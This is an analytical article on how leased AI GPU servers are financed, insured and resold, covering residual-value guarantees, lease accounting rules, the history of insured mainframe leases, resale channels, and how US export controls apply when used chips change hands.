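A lessor might expect a $300,000 server to be worth $150,000 at the end of the lease. Pinsent Masons reads Nvidia's guarantee as a floor of $75,000. Nvidia's own words can naturally be read as covering any shortfall below $150,000, with a maximum payment of $75,000. If the server sells for $100,000, Nvidia pays nothing under the first reading and $50,000 under the second.

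| Server sells for | Floor at $75,000 pays | Shortfall cover capped at $75,000 pays |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |
| $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

The shortfall cover always pays at least as much as the floor, and far more in a moderate slump. With the shortfall cover, the lessor bears no loss unless the server sells for less than $75,000, whereas with the floor it bears the first $75,000 of any loss and is protected only if prices collapse.

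Nvidia's wording deserves more weight because Nvidia would pay, but it does not specify the expected value from which to measure a shortfall. The wording could even mean that Nvidia pays a quarter of any shortfall, which would be $12,500 when the server sells for $100,000. If Nvidia supported 25% of everything the platforms hope to finance, its maximum cost would be $125 billion, slightly more than all the guarantees it has disclosed. But Nvidia has offered support only "in some cases", so the real figure should be lower.

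Pinsent Masons adds that the guarantee would be between Nvidia and the investors, so lessees should not assume they could claim on it. Neither account describes Nvidia taking the chips back. If the final agreements gave Nvidia that right, the used chips would return to the company with the best records of where they first went. If Nvidia only covered a shortfall in the chips' value, the financing company would sell them to someone else.

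### Why the lessee wants someone else to give the guarantee

Accounting rules give lessees a reason to prefer a guarantee from an outsider. Under the US lease standard, ASC 842, and the international one, IFRS 16, a company must record almost any lease longer than a year as a liability. But US companies generally report operating lease liabilities separately from debt, an advantage they lose if the lease counts as a finance lease.

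Under ASC 842, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests. Four are whether the lessee will own the asset at the end, is reasonably certain to use an option to buy it, has it for most of its useful life, or is leasing something so specialised that the lessor would have no other use for it. The fifth is whether the present value of the rent, plus that of any residual value the lessee itself has guaranteed, is substantially all of what the asset is worth. Companies usually take that to mean at least 90%.

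For the $300,000 server, whether the lease reaches 90% of the price depends on who guarantees the $90,000 residual. At the 0.75% monthly rate used earlier, the 36 rent payments are worth $231,227 at the start, or 77% of the price. If the lessee guarantees the whole residual, it must add the residual's present value of $68,773, which brings the total to 100%. The most it could guarantee without reaching 90% is about $50,700. If Nvidia or an insurer guarantees the $90,000 instead, the lessee leaves the guarantee out of its calculation and stays at 77%.

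If the lease meets none of the five tests, US rules require the lessor to repeat the last one, also counting guarantees from unrelated outsiders. In the example, that brings the lessor's total to 100%. If the lessor will probably collect the money, it then treats the lease as a kind of loan and replaces the server in its books with a sum owed to it. So the same contract can be an operating lease for the neocloud and a financing for the lessor. The guarantee has to cover individual machines, so a lessor can't count one that offsets gains on some servers against losses on others. Index-settled cover would probably fail too, because it doesn't assure the value of any particular server.

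A lessee can also give a large guarantee without recording a large liability. For the 90% test, ASC 842 counts the full amount the lessee guarantees, but the liability includes only what the lessee will probably have to pay. A company that expects its equipment to hold its value may record nothing for the guarantee. This helps explain how Meta's operating lease in Louisiana could include one. The guarantee has to be small enough, relative to the rent and the price, to keep the total below the 90% threshold.

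Under IFRS 16, lessees no longer distinguish between operating and finance leases. A lessee adds the amount it expects to pay under its own guarantee to its lease liability. The distinction now affects only the lessor's accounts under the international rules, though Pinsent Masons advises businesses to check which kind of lease they have. The lessor counts a third party's guarantee if that party can afford to honour it.

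American lessees therefore have the most to gain from an outside guarantee. It allows a lessor to quote a low rent without pushing the lessee into a finance lease. The arrangement also works only if the server does not effectively become the lessee's property, so the lessor must be prepared to take it back.

### A trader that takes the servers back

EPOKA, a trader in used computer equipment that ships from Denmark, already advertises a takeover guarantee for GPUs. According to EPOKA's *GPU leasing is blocked by one problem. We solve it*, a client sends it a list of the hardware, and EPOKA commits to a price before the client signs the lease. EPOKA then confirms on site that the equipment is in place. When the agreement ends, it pays the price and collects the servers. It then wipes their data, tests and refurbishes them, and resells them to businesses around the world, while the client "has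 no further involvement".

Of the offers described here, this one most clearly puts used chips on the market. A financing company with no warehouse and no list of buyers can lease out servers knowing that someone will take them away. The offer also adds another owner between the lessee and the next user. The financing company knows that EPOKA took the server, but it need not know who bought it from EPOKA. EPOKA would know where the server was at the start and end of the lease and who bought it afterward, but that information would be in a trader's private files.

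EPOKA says its guarantee is not insurance, because it improves the terms of the lease from the start instead of paying out after a loss, but a good insurance policy would also persuade a lender to offer better terms from the start. The guarantor's ability to pay matters more. Regulators require insurers to hold capital against their policies. EPOKA says it will pay from its own committed capital, so a lessor must judge whether it could pay in a slump. A general fall in chip prices would raise the cost of all its guarantees at once and reduce the value of the servers it already had in stock.

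EPOKA also sells a *Residual Value Option*, under which the client pays a yearly premium and decides at the end whether to sell the equipment to EPOKA at the guaranteed price, keep it, or negotiate cover for a further period. If the guaranteed price were $90,000, a client would sell EPOKA a server worth $60,000, but would keep one worth $150,000 or sell it elsewhere. EPOKA would therefore receive servers under the option mainly when prices were weak, whereas under the takeover guarantee it receives them in good markets as well.

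EPOKA sets the premium case by case, based on the type of equipment, the length of the lease, how easily the hardware sells, and how concentrated the risk is. One €10 million GPU cluster is therefore assessed differently from ten €1 million installations. EPOKA is less clear about what happens when prices fall. It promises to buy the equipment at the guaranteed price, but it describes settlement as paying "the difference" and handling the logistics. If it pays only the difference, this is shortfall cover, and the client may still own the server. A lessor would want the contract to specify whether EPOKA buys the equipment or only covers the shortfall.

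### What insurers have offered

The best-documented insurance covers lenders. USD.AI is a decentralised platform that makes loans secured on GPUs. Musselwhite (2026), in *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re*, reported in March that the company Barker would use AI to value the chips behind each new loan. If a borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than Barker predicted, its warranty pays the difference. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, reinsures all of it through a subsidiary.

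In effect, Munich Re has insured the accuracy of Barker's valuations rather than the loans themselves. Suppose a borrower defaults while owing $140,000, and the lender sells the seized server for $110,000, leaving a $30,000 loss. If Barker had predicted $160,000, the insured gap between the prediction and the sale price is $50,000, which more than covers the loss. If Barker had predicted $120,000, the gap is only $10,000, and the lender still loses $20,000. A senior executive at USD.AI's developer called this "100% coverage against loss given default". That is right only if the loan never exceeds the predicted value, so a cautious valuation protects the lender only if the lender also lends less.

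The chips go to whoever buys them in the liquidation. Neither Barker nor Munich Re has to take them or find a user for them. The cover pays only after a default, so it does not cause a healthy neocloud to give up its servers.

Start-ups are offering cover to owners too. Matcha, which began in San Francisco in 2025, sells insurance that guarantees a minimum resale price for GPU servers so that owners can borrow against them more easily, according to Coverager's *Matcha Holdings*. This appears to be shortfall cover, but whether Matcha would ever take the server itself depends on the terms of its policies.

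In November 2026 Arbol, a company best known for weather insurance, launched an index-settled policy for the residual value of GPUs (Willard 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*). Index-settled policies are attractive because they pay faster. According to Arbol's *Parametric 101*, they pay on data from an independent source, such as the US National Weather Service, whereas a conventional insurer often has to inspect the damage first.

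Index insurance for used AI chips would have no data source comparable to the weather service. Advertised rents differ so much from actual ones that the choice of index could decide whether a policy paid. An index of rents would also understate any fall in resale prices, which swing more widely. An insurer could adjust for this by paying more for each point that the index falls, but it would need resale data to know how much more. If the index is good enough, though, this form of cover is the least likely to move chips to a new user, because a lessor could collect the money and leave the server where it is.

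*Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from September that Nvidia had also held early talks with insurers, which might not lead to any deals. Under one idea, similar to Barker's cover but on a larger scale, the insurer would pay the lender if a neocloud defaulted and its chips sold for less than it owed. Nvidia was working on one possible structure with Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, and had given at least one insurer data on how quickly its chips lose value and what computing power might be worth in future. It had also considered joining groups of insurers, hedge funds and asset managers that would back financing deals.

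Nvidia's data would help an insurer that has little other data to use. But Nvidia benefits if the insurer charges less, because cheaper cover means cheaper loans and more sales. Nvidia also knows more than anyone else about what it will release next, and an insurer could not work out from old sales data how much a future chip will reduce the value of the ones it is covering.

There may also not be enough insurance to meet demand. Dina reports that Lee Harris, the Financial Times' insurance correspondent, said many large traditional insurers had already reached their limits for exposure to AI companies. Harris added that the whole insurance industry was small compared with AI investment. Hedge funds could take on some of the risk, but they would charge for it, and a lessor might then find it cheaper to assume a lower residual value and charge more rent.

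### Computer leases at Lloyd's in the 1970s

Insurers have covered a similar risk before, and it went badly. In the 1970s, leasing companies such as Itel bought IBM mainframes and leased them to businesses for less than IBM charged, which was profitable only if the machines stayed in demand for years. But customers often wanted the right to cancel early, and lenders were reluctant to finance machines that might be returned. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors back insurance policies, agreed to insure the leasing companies against this risk. The policies made up the lost income if a customer cancelled and the leasing company could not find another at a high enough rent.

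IBM then announced machines that did far more computing for the money, the 3033 in 1977 and the 4300 series in January 1979. Customers cancelled leases on older System/370 machines, and the leasing companies could re-lease them only at much lower rents, if at all. The claims ran into hundreds of millions of dollars, among the largest losses Lloyd's had yet suffered. Itel filed for bankruptcy in January 1981.

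The underwriters may have underestimated their risk because they paid only if a customer canceled and the used machine then rented for less. If the two events were independent, claims would be rare. But an IBM announcement caused both at once, for thousands of machines in the same few months. Insurance normally relies on losses happening at different times to different people, so the underwriters could do little to spread these.

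Barker's cover and the cover Nvidia has discussed with insurers would pay out if a borrower defaults and its chips sell for a low price. A fall in GPU rents would make both events more likely, because it would reduce the neocloud's income and the value of its chips at the same time. An insurer that multiplied the usual chance of default by the usual chance of a low price would therefore charge too little.

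GPU leases are safer to insure in one respect than the mainframe leases Lloyd's covered, which customers could cancel whenever a better machine came along. A neocloud on a three-year lease owes the rent even if a faster chip comes out, and it loses its business if it stops paying. Insurance that pays only at the end of a lease or after a default should therefore produce fewer claims than the Lloyd's policies did, at least until many leases end in a year when resale prices are low.

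IBM's mainframes also had the advantage that Nvidia claims for its chips, a large number of customers using the same software. Newer machines could run most of the programs written for older ones, so a used System/370 had many potential buyers. Its price fell anyway, because the same compatibility made it easy for those buyers to choose a newer, better machine instead.

On the other hand, insurers today know that new chips are coming and can build that into the premium. Estimating how much each release will affect older chips is much harder. An insurer that had expected Blackwell to make H100 rents collapse would have charged too much and lost the business. One that treats the recent shortage as normal could repeat the Lloyd's mistake.

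The biggest difference is that the manufacturer may now share the loss. IBM did not have to pay the Lloyd's claims, however much its new machines lowered the value of the old ones. If Nvidia supports residual values, it will lose some money when a new generation of chips lowers the value of the old one. This probably would not slow Nvidia down. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and any payments on residual values would be spread over several years.

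Nvidia's guarantees also carry a risk that Lloyd's did not pose for the leasing companies, because Nvidia's income depends on demand for AI chips. If that demand fell sharply, lessors would claim on the guarantees while Nvidia's own sales were falling. Nvidia is rich enough to absorb a good deal of this, but it would be least able to pay when lessors most needed the money. Lloyd's underwriters had other business, such as shipping and property, that did not depend on demand for computers. Lessors therefore have a reason to want insurers involved as well, even if insurers can take only a small share of the risk.

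## Resale: where AI chips go after their first user

When a lease ends or a borrower defaults, often nobody sells the chips. They may stay where they are, with the same user or a new one, or they may leave the building. The second step of the argument, that resale passes chips to owners whom no record names, assumes a sale.

| What happens | Title | Location | Operator | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
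| The lessee renews | Same | Same | Same | Lessor and lessee |
| The lessor finds a new tenant for the installed chips | Same | Same | Often changes | Lessor and tenants |
| The owner moves the chips to another of its buildings | Same | Changes | Same | Owner |
| A buyer takes over the whole cluster | Changes | Usually the same | Changes, unless the lessee is the buyer | Buyer, seller and data centre |
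| A refurbisher or broker resells the chips | Changes, often more than once | Changes | Changes | Each trader, for its own purchase and sale |
| The owner sells through a marketplace | Changes | Usually changes | Changes | Buyer, seller and perhaps the marketplace |
| A lender takes over after a default | May change | Usually the same | May change | Lender, and a court in a bankruptcy |

Somebody has a record in every case, so the claim is wrong if it means that nobody knows who has the chips. But most of these records are private, so a chip can have a fully documented owner and still be outside the tracked supply. This is most likely when a small buyer gets the chip through a refurbisher, broker or marketplace.

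### Chips that stay with their owner

Renewing a lease changes only the rent and the end date, so a chip that was counted correctly before the renewal is still counted correctly after it.

When a lessor finds a new tenant for installed chips, a count of chips by owner also stays accurate, but a count by user becomes outdated. Nvidia may learn about some of these changes through its matching service, described in NVIDIA's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*. Its cloud partners use the service to offer idle capacity to AI companies, and Nvidia verifies both sides. It would not see a deal that a cloud company arranged by itself.

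Some AI start-ups are also reselling rented computing time they can't use, according to brokers cited in Faisal (2026), *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. The chips don't change owners, although people call this a resale market. The arrangement does put another company between a machine's owner and its user.

An owner can also move chips between its own buildings, for example to free a modern data centre for newer models. The owner's asset register shows the move, and customs authorities may get a declaration if the chips cross a border, but nobody else outside the company needs to be told. The move doesn't affect published counts of chips by owner, but it makes a record of their locations out of date.

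### Selling a cluster where it stands

The lessee may buy a running cluster through an option in its lease, in which case only the ownership changes. Another cloud company may also buy the cluster and take over the building's lease and perhaps some of the staff.

According to Princeton CITP, the likely buyers of used H100s are largely companies that already own such chips. These buyers are probably the easiest to identify. If CITP is right, many large clusters will pass from one well-known company to another. A count that misses such a sale will list the wrong owner, but someone can correct it by asking at the data center.

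Smaller sales of installed equipment may become more common. Nodestream (2026), a hardware dealer in Houston, plans to sell GPUs "already racked in data centers" by the end of 2027. A server could then change owners several times without leaving its rack. The data-centre operator would be the party outside the sale most likely to know about it, since it has to bill someone for the space and power.

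### What a refurbisher does

Servers that leave the building often go to a refurbisher, which may have bought them at auction, from a lessor, or under a take-back promise like EPOKA's. The refurbisher's staff disconnect the machines, list their serial numbers and truck them to a workshop.

The staff then erase the previous user's data. A GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so they mostly erase the server's drives and the settings stored on its management chips. The refurbisher Sims Lifecycle Services links its certificate of erasure to each serial number.

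Sims then tests each GPU by running it at full load and comparing its speed with the manufacturer's figures. It inspects the connectors, pins and cooling surfaces with a camera, and looks for silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without crashing. Finally, it checks that the firmware matches the label. The broker ReluTech reports that buyers have received A30s, a cheaper Nvidia chip, relabelled as A100s. After any repairs, the refurbisher grades the machine and sells it.

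Some buyers test used GPUs themselves. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-GPU cluster built entirely from second-hand parts and run for a year. The team bought V100s for about $200 each in 2024, stress-tested them, rejected the unsuitable ones and allowed for 10% spare capacity. Of the 58 incidents in that year, 50 needed only a reset or restart. The other eight were hardware failures, in five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

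The researchers report an annual device failure rate of about 6.25%, but they divided all eight failures by the number of GPUs. Only one of the 128 GPUs failed, or 0.8%, which is about the same as the rate for H100s on the Delta research cluster. One failure is too few to establish a rate, and the researchers had already removed the weakest cards. Still, the result gives buyers some reason to trust used chips that have passed a stress test.

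A refurbisher that follows this process can match each serial number to a supplier and a buyer, but the erasure certificate it gives the previous owner doesn't name the buyer.

Resold chips are harder to trace when they pass through several traders. Suppose a financing company sells 100 servers to a refurbisher, which sells 40 to a broker, which sells ten to a cloud company in Brazil. The financing company knows only the refurbisher, and the Brazilian company may know only the broker. Anyone tracing the ten servers would need records from both the refurbisher and the broker. ReluTech recommends documents that record every transfer of the hardware, starting with its original sale. These would let the last buyer trace the servers' history, but they would help an outsider only if that buyer shared them.

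The manufacturer may not hear from the new owner either. Cao and colleagues point out that second-hand buyers have no vendor support and must learn to diagnose and repair the hardware themselves. A company that does its own repairs has little reason to tell Nvidia or Dell that it owns the machine.

### Cards, boards and racks

The easiest GPU to resell is a single card that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. An H100 in this form draws about 350 watts, and an ordinary server can power and cool it. A seller with 1,000 cards can sell them to 1,000 different buyers, including people who want one for a desktop computer.

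Most of the GPUs in large AI clusters come in a different form, called SXM. These are modules that bolt to a board, usually eight to a board, with fast links between them. A module does not work without a matching board, so traders usually sell the populated board or the whole server. An eight-H100 server needs about ten kilowatts, which is more than many office server rooms can supply, but a conventional air-cooled data centre can usually take a few of them.

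A buyer who can find boards can still split up the modules. Cao and colleagues put their V100 modules on second-hand boards that link four GPUs each, with two boards to a server. Records have to identify each module, because a list of server serial numbers stops being useful once someone has moved the chips to other servers.

Nvidia's newest systems are much harder to reuse. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack that draws about 120 kilowatts. A seller could remove the four-GPU trays, but the trays depend on the rack for cooling, power and links to the other GPUs. A buyer therefore needs either a similar rack for the trays or a building that can support the whole system.

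ReluTech offers the NVL72 through its resale channels, though it describes this generation as harder to find. The industry has little experience reusing these racks after a full first lease, because Nvidia only began shipping them in volume in 2025 and the first three-year leases will not end until 2028. Linda Li of the refurbisher Re-Teck argues that owners should plan a machine's next use before installing it, or risk being left with valuable but idle equipment (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Re-Teck would profit from such planning, but the advice makes sense because few buildings can accommodate these racks.

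The chips that are easiest to lose track of therefore tend to provide the least computing power. The 128 V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster have about the same combined peak speed as 16 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic, and they use far more electricity for the same work. Cao and colleagues found that, at Chinese power prices, the cluster could run an eight-billion-parameter language model for as little as a sixth of the cost of using H100s. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the cluster cost about 1.5 times as much as H100s over three years, even though the V100s cost only $60 each at March 2026 prices. Buyers with cheap electricity and small models have the most to gain from chips this old.

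Liquid-cooled racks contain far more computing power, but fewer data centres can house them. For the next few years, eight-GPU H100 servers are a bigger concern than either, because they are still powerful, many of their first leases are ending, and a small cloud company can install them without rebuilding its data centre.

### Marketplaces and their checks

Compute Exchange, which started as a marketplace for rented GPU capacity, began arranging sales of used and refurbished GPUs on 17 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a buyer submits a request and the company matches it with "qualified suppliers", then helps with sourcing, logistics and completing the deal. Compute Exchange says it is neutral between buyers and sellers.

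SiliconANGLE does not explain how suppliers qualify and describes no checks on buyers, though there may be some. Compute Exchange helps with delivery, so it will probably learn where the machines are going and could hold a useful record of each sale, even if it never meant to track chips. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price benchmarks, so the new marketplace could improve public information about prices without revealing any buyers.

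Nodestream, which opened a competing marketplace in August, is much more specific. Its press release says that buyers and sellers must pass checks on their business identity, money laundering, export controls and ability to pay, and that it traces hardware by serial number. The release doesn't show how carefully Nodestream carries out these checks.

Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* is one example of the record such checks produce. The form collects the buyer's registered address, the names of anyone who owns 25% or more of it, the hardware it wants, the data centre where it will install the machines and their intended use. An authorised person must sign the form, which Edgevana expects to take about 15 minutes.

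If every seller collected these details, together they would have the name and address of almost every new owner. But the details come from the buyer and describe its plans on the day of purchase. A company that truthfully names a data centre in Malaysia can move or sell the servers a year later, and Edgevana's form would still list the old address.

In *Source GPUs That Are Ready to Earn*, the rental platform Vast.ai offers to find and test new or refurbished GPUs for people who want to rent them out through its service. These owners install Vast.ai's software to find customers, so the platform can presumably see their machines for as long as they stay connected. A used card sold this way may therefore be easier to find, even in someone's home, than a server in a private company's data centre.

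### When a lender takes over

Compute Law Blog notes that US lenders can foreclose on GPUs under the Uniform Commercial Code, the commercial law that the states share. After a default, a lender can sell or lease out the equipment without first removing it from the borrower's building. Lenders usually file a public notice of their claim when they make the loan. The notice names the borrower, but it need not give the chips' serial numbers or location, and it does not identify a later buyer.

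Control of a cluster could change hands without the chips being moved. In June 2025, Morgan Stanley began raising $5 billion for xAI through two loans and secured notes, Fortune (2025) reported. According to McNulty, the contract allowed the lenders to take over Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs outside Memphis, if xAI defaulted. They could then rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money.

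Under those terms, the lenders would have decided who used the chips but might never have owned them. A right to collect rent until the loan is repaid suggests that xAI would have kept title and eventually got the cluster back. If the lenders had instead foreclosed and bought Colossus themselves, they would have become its owners. In either case, they would have had strong reason to leave the GPUs in place and hire someone to run them.

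The lenders never used this right, and it has now ended, although McNulty described it as current in May 2026. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier that year, took out a $20 billion unsecured loan in March. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, it used the money to repay xAI's two loans and secured notes, along with older debts of the social network X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) had reported that Morgan Stanley was telling lenders to expect full repayment.

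Colossus soon had an outside tenant anyway. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and the newer Colossus II nearby, though either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic took all of the original Colossus, which by then held more than 220,000 GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Within a year of the loan, the cluster had a new parent company, creditors and main user.

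Those changes are public because SpaceX had to describe them to investors before listing its shares. A private neocloud with 2,000 GPUs could go through the same changes and tell only its lenders and customers.

Some of xAI's chips had a separate owner from the start. Quartz described a plan for an investment vehicle to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years, funded by about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. McNulty names Valor Equity Partners as the lead equity investor. SpaceX later recorded an equipment lease with Valor as $4.5 billion of debt, according to Pau and Weinberg, and its prospectus does not list that lease among the debts SpaceX repaid in March. When such a lease ends, the investors own chips in a building that SpaceX controls, so SpaceX is the obvious company to renew the lease or buy the chips.

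### How many chips have changed hands

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many AI chips have been resold or where they went. The available estimates differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts the resale value of GPUs displaced by AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, without giving a source. That would be about 1.5 million chips if all were A100s at $2,800, the bottom of the company's price range, or about 227,000 if all were H100s at $18,500, the used price given by Cao and colleagues. Some of the displaced chips may not have been sold, since owners can move them to another building. Sales in the CCIR dataset, which excludes private deals, total less than 1% of the $4.2 billion.

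Cao and colleagues estimate the supply of used chips from sales of new ones. Nvidia shipped more than three million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and they assume that owners phase out many of them after about three years, which would put millions on the used market in each cycle. On that assumption, the 2023 chips should be reaching the used market now. But ReluTech describes the supply of used H100s as "tightly held", and CoreWeave has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Many owners are evidently keeping their chips longer than three years.

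Marketplaces' own figures are little help in measuring the resale market. Compute Exchange reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but these may not lead to sales, and a buyer may send the same request to several dealers. Nodestream says its trading desk has closed $330 million of hardware deals but doesn't say how much of that was for used GPUs. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* shows a price of $25,860 for an H100 but labels its figures as illustrative.

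An eBay listing from October 2026 better illustrates what outsiders can learn. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reported that Core 4 Solutions was offering 300 racks of used equipment, including 9,600 A100s, for $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per GPU including the processors and racks. The asking price was more than twice the total value of the sales in the CCIR dataset, and the lot contained nearly as many GPUs as the dataset has units.

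The listing shows that someone was trying to sell a large used cluster and roughly what they hoped to get for it, but not that anyone paid that price. Dealers can advertise equipment they haven't yet bought, and several can advertise the same machines. Adding up listings could therefore count one cluster many times, and would still miss private sales.

A listing also can't show where the machines will go. If the 9,600 A100s were in eight-GPU servers, each server would cost about $49,750. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers were selling in China for up to $82,000 in June. The price gap gives a buyer a reason to send the servers to China, but the listing would look the same if they were going to a US university.

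## Export controls on a second sale

Export controls still apply to chips after a resale, but for many lawful sales, nobody has to report that the chips have a new owner. The dealer offering 9,600 used A100s on eBay could sell them to a US university without telling any government agency, but would need a licence to ship them to China. The third step of the argument, that export controls do not extend to the new owners of resold chips, conflates whether the law applies with whether anyone in government hears of the sale.

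### The controls attach to the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods regardless of who owns them. They cover everything inside the United States, US-made goods anywhere, and many goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The last group matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A Danish refurbisher that ships an H100 therefore has to follow the same rules as Nvidia, even if the refurbisher has never dealt with an American company.

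The regulations govern three kinds of event. An export sends an item out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country.

A sale by itself is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If a buyer in Germany takes title to a cluster and the company already using it continues the same work, there is no transfer. But if the owner keeps title and hands the cluster to a new tenant, that can be an in-country transfer.

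Whether export controls cover an AI chip depends mainly on its performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and a B200 about 36,000. The controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, some less powerful chips with high performance relative to their area, and servers that contain any of these.

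A controlled chip stays controlled as it ages, unless BIS changes the thresholds. The A100, released in 2020, exceeds the main threshold by only 4%. The V100, with a total processing performance of about 2,000, falls outside these controls, though a seller would still need a licence to ship one to certain military users or blacklisted companies.

### When a used chip needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the chips are going, who will receive them and what they will be used for. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the destination and use tests.

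The destination test covers countries, including China, that the regulations list for reasons of national security, missile proliferation or arms embargoes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

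The second test is the November 2023 headquarters rule, which the new rule left in place. It covers companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The third test concerns use, and since November it has covered data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.

The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. A sale of H100s to an ordinary cloud company in Poland or Japan therefore needs no licence in December 2026.

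### What a seller has to know

The rule on data-centre use applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The regulations define the term more broadly than ordinary usage does, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately ignored or avoided the facts.

The destination and headquarters tests can apply even if the seller does not know the relevant facts. A dealer that ships H100s to a Chinese-owned company in Japan without a licence has broken the rules even if it thought the company was Japanese. BIS can fine it up to roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for selling ten servers at $200,000 each would be $4 million. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only if the seller acted wilfully.

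BIS also publishes warning signs, including a buyer that will not explain what it wants the goods for, has little business history, offers cash for something expensive, declines installation or maintenance, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. A seller that notices one must ask more questions. If the answers do not resolve the concern, it should hold back the goods or take the case to BIS.

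Several of these signs are less useful for second-hand chips. The buyers include young cloud companies with little history, and some buyers do their own repairs, so they don't need a maintenance contract. A dealer would lose much of its legitimate trade if it treated every such buyer as suspicious, but if it got used to ignoring the signs, it could miss a buyer who was hiding something.

BIS's traditional guidance does not require exporters to check what a customer says about itself if there are no warning signs. Under the November rule, however, BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. A small refurbisher could therefore have to trace the shareholders of a buyer in Singapore through several holding companies.

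### Who hears about the sale

Exporters and re-exporters must keep their contracts, invoices, correspondence and shipping papers for five years. The period runs from the latest of the export, any later re-export they know about, or the end of the transaction. They do not have to find out about later re-exports, and they have to hand over the records only if an investigator asks for them.

Some chips stay in use longer than the five years for which exporters must keep records. Google, for example, ran its P100s for nine years. If a dealer exports a server in 2026 and hears nothing more about it, the dealer can discard its records in 2031, when the server may be on its third owner.

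Government agencies receive information from two sources, licence applications and the electronic filings that US exporters make for most shipments in which goods of one type are worth more than $2,500. An application names the parties, the goods and their intended use. A filing gives the exporter, the foreign recipient, the destination, a product code and the value, but not normally serial numbers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that a filing takes three minutes to complete. Most shipments to Canada that need no licence are exempt from filing.

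The filings are confidential, so researchers cannot use them to correct their counts. They also do not cover sales outside the United States. If a dealer in Germany sells an H100 server to a cloud company in Poland, for example, it makes no US filing.

### Four second sales

If a US lessor sells 100 returned H100 servers to a US broker, nothing leaves the country, so the sale needs no licence and the lessor doesn't have to report it. The lessor's main duty comes from a general prohibition on dealing in goods when it knows that someone has broken export rules with them or is about to. The lessor can go ahead if the broker says only that it will resell the servers, but must stop if the broker says it has a customer in Shenzhen and no export licence.

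If the broker exports the servers, it must find out who will use them and where, and it makes the electronic filing. The filing names the broker as exporter but does not connect the shipment to the lessor or to the servers' first user. A government analyst would see 100 servers going to Poland and might not realise that a neocloud had been using them in Texas.

In the second case, a lessor in Malaysia sells 50 servers to a cloud company in Singapore. This sale is a re-export. Before 19 November 2026, it needed no US licence unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or otherwise restricted. It now needs a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American, in which case the lessor must send a report. The lessor has to check who owns the buyer, how the buyer will use the servers, and whether it will rent them to Chinese companies.

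If the lessor complies, BIS will learn about the second sale, and perhaps about the servers for the first time, because Nvidia's partners could have sold them into Malaysia in 2024 without a licence. The second sale would therefore create a better government record than the first. Malaysia's government may also learn of the sale, because in July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring at least 30 days' notice before anyone exported or transshipped advanced US AI chips.

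What the rule requires depends heavily on the destination, though. The Malaysian lessor could sell the same servers to an ordinary cloud company in Japan without asking BIS for permission or reporting the sale. The rule may therefore push some lawful sales toward countries where they leave no US record.

The third seller is a lender that has seized servers in Ohio and wants to auction them. If an American company wins, the sale is domestic and the lender is in the same position as the first lessor. If a foreign company wins, the lender can become the exporter, responsible for checking the buyer and obtaining any licence, unless the buyer agrees in writing to take on that responsibility and appoints an agent in the United States. The lender therefore has good reason to screen bidders before the auction.

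Commercial law requires the lender to notify the borrower, and often other creditors, of the sale, but not BIS. In a bankruptcy, the court may approve the sale in a public order that names the buyer, giving researchers a record they would not get from a private sale. The court can also clear the servers of other creditors' claims, but the servers remain subject to export controls.

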